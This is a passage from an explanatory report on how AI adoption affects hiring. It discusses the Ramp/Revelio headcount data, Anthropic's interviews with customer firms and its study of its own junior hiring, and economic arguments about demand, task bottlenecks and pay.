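American data on AI spending suggest the opposite. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* summarises a study of nearly 22,000 firms by the financial company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Among firms that began spending at least $100 a month on AI, the highest-spending third increased their headcount by 10.2% over two years. Entry-level jobs, including those in sales and customer service, drove the growth. Lower-spending firms showed no significant change in headcount.

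Those high spenders paid an average of only $33 a month per employee, which seems too little to cause so much growth. Growing firms probably buy more software of every kind. The Danish study handles this problem better because it compares each firm with its own past, but it comes from a small country with different labour laws and covers firms that adopted AI unusually early.

### Hiring at Anthropic's customers and at Anthropic

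For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Massenkoff, McCrory and the sociologist Nathan Wilmers conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. In most cases, a growing company planned to skip hires it would once have needed. About a third of the reductions came from leaving posts empty after people resigned.

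One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it set up an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. The people who would have filled those jobs wouldn't count as laid off, and many wouldn't know the jobs had been planned.

*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many companies also used fewer contractors, especially offshore ones. US employment records don't include workers abroad. If a company replaces an overseas call centre with Claude, this use can raise the score of American customer service representatives, while the job losses appear only in another country's statistics.

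The companies were all paying customers, and the researchers chose them for variety rather than to represent the economy, so the two-thirds figure doesn't apply to US firms in general. Managers may also prefer to credit AI for a hiring freeze they would have imposed anyway. Still, both their accounts and the Danish records indicate that employers adjusted their workforces more through hiring than through layoffs.

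In Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that juniors made up a shrinking share of technical hires while AI agents took on much more work. According to figures from the full report cited in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and mid-2026, and their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an April 2026 survey, around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

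These figures are shares of technical hiring, which continued to grow as Anthropic's workforce tripled in a year. If technical hiring had also tripled, a fall in the junior share from 27% to 9% would have left the number of junior hires unchanged. The shares show that Anthropic's growth favoured experienced people, but not that it hired fewer juniors.

Anthropic may be an early example of what happens when a company uses AI very heavily, but it is an unusual employer. It can attract experienced engineers more easily than most firms, which gives it less reason to train beginners. It also benefits if customers believe that its product does the work of junior staff. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) notes that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the framing of Anthropic's report and the motives behind it ahead of an expected stock market listing.

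### Why a high score need not mean fewer jobs

If AI makes an occupation's work cheaper, customers may buy more of it. Programmers spend about 84% of their time on covered tasks, according to the earlier estimate from average coverage. If AI halved the time those tasks take, a program that used to need 100 hours would need 58, and the same programmers could write 72% more software. Employers would need fewer programmers if demand for software grew by less than 72% and more if it grew by more, but observed exposure doesn't measure demand.

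The tasks that AI doesn't cover can also become a bottleneck. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents. If clients most need good strategy, she can give it more attention, and each hour of her work becomes more valuable. The result looks like help for the lawyer, even though it began with automating one of her tasks.

Steele and Cruz express this idea as a formula for an analyst who writes reports with the help of software:

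reports = [0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5 × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A is the software's contribution, H is the analyst's work, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. Ten units of each produce 10 reports. The table shows what happens when AI makes the software twice as effective. Steele and Cruz calculate the outputs of 13.3 and 14.8, and the other figures follow from the same formula.

| How easily software replaces the analyst | Reports with the same analyst work | Analyst work needed for 10 reports |
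|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ρ approaches −∞) | 10 | 10 units |
| With difficulty (ρ = −1) | 13.3 | 6.7 units |
| Easily (ρ = 0.8) | 14.8 | 1.8 units |

The last two rows differ by only 1.5 reports if the analyst keeps working as much as before. But if the employer wants only 10 reports, it can cut her work by a third in one case and by more than 80% in the other. Similar productivity gains can therefore have very different effects on employment, depending on demand and on how much the remaining work needs a person.

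Anthropic itself shows signs of such a bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even its non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Its hiring managers now emphasize judgment and autonomy more. Some of Anthropic's customers have likewise moved people to code review, sales judgment, and strategic decisions. Experienced workers usually do this kind of work, which may explain how AI could reduce demand for beginners without reducing experienced workers' employment.

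Automation can change pay as well as the number of jobs. Gans draws on work by Autor and Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert tasks in an occupation. If software takes over routine bookkeeping, accounting clerks are left with unusual cases and clients' problems. Fewer people can do that job, so pay may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest tasks instead, more people qualify, and employment may rise while pay falls. Two occupations with the same observed exposure could therefore have opposite changes in employment and pay.

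Employers can also change what a job involves. If Claude writes most of the code, a firm may ask its programmers to work out what users need, design the software and check the results, which is closer to the official description of a software developer. If the firm then changed their job titles, the records would show fewer programmers and more developers, even if everyone still worked there.
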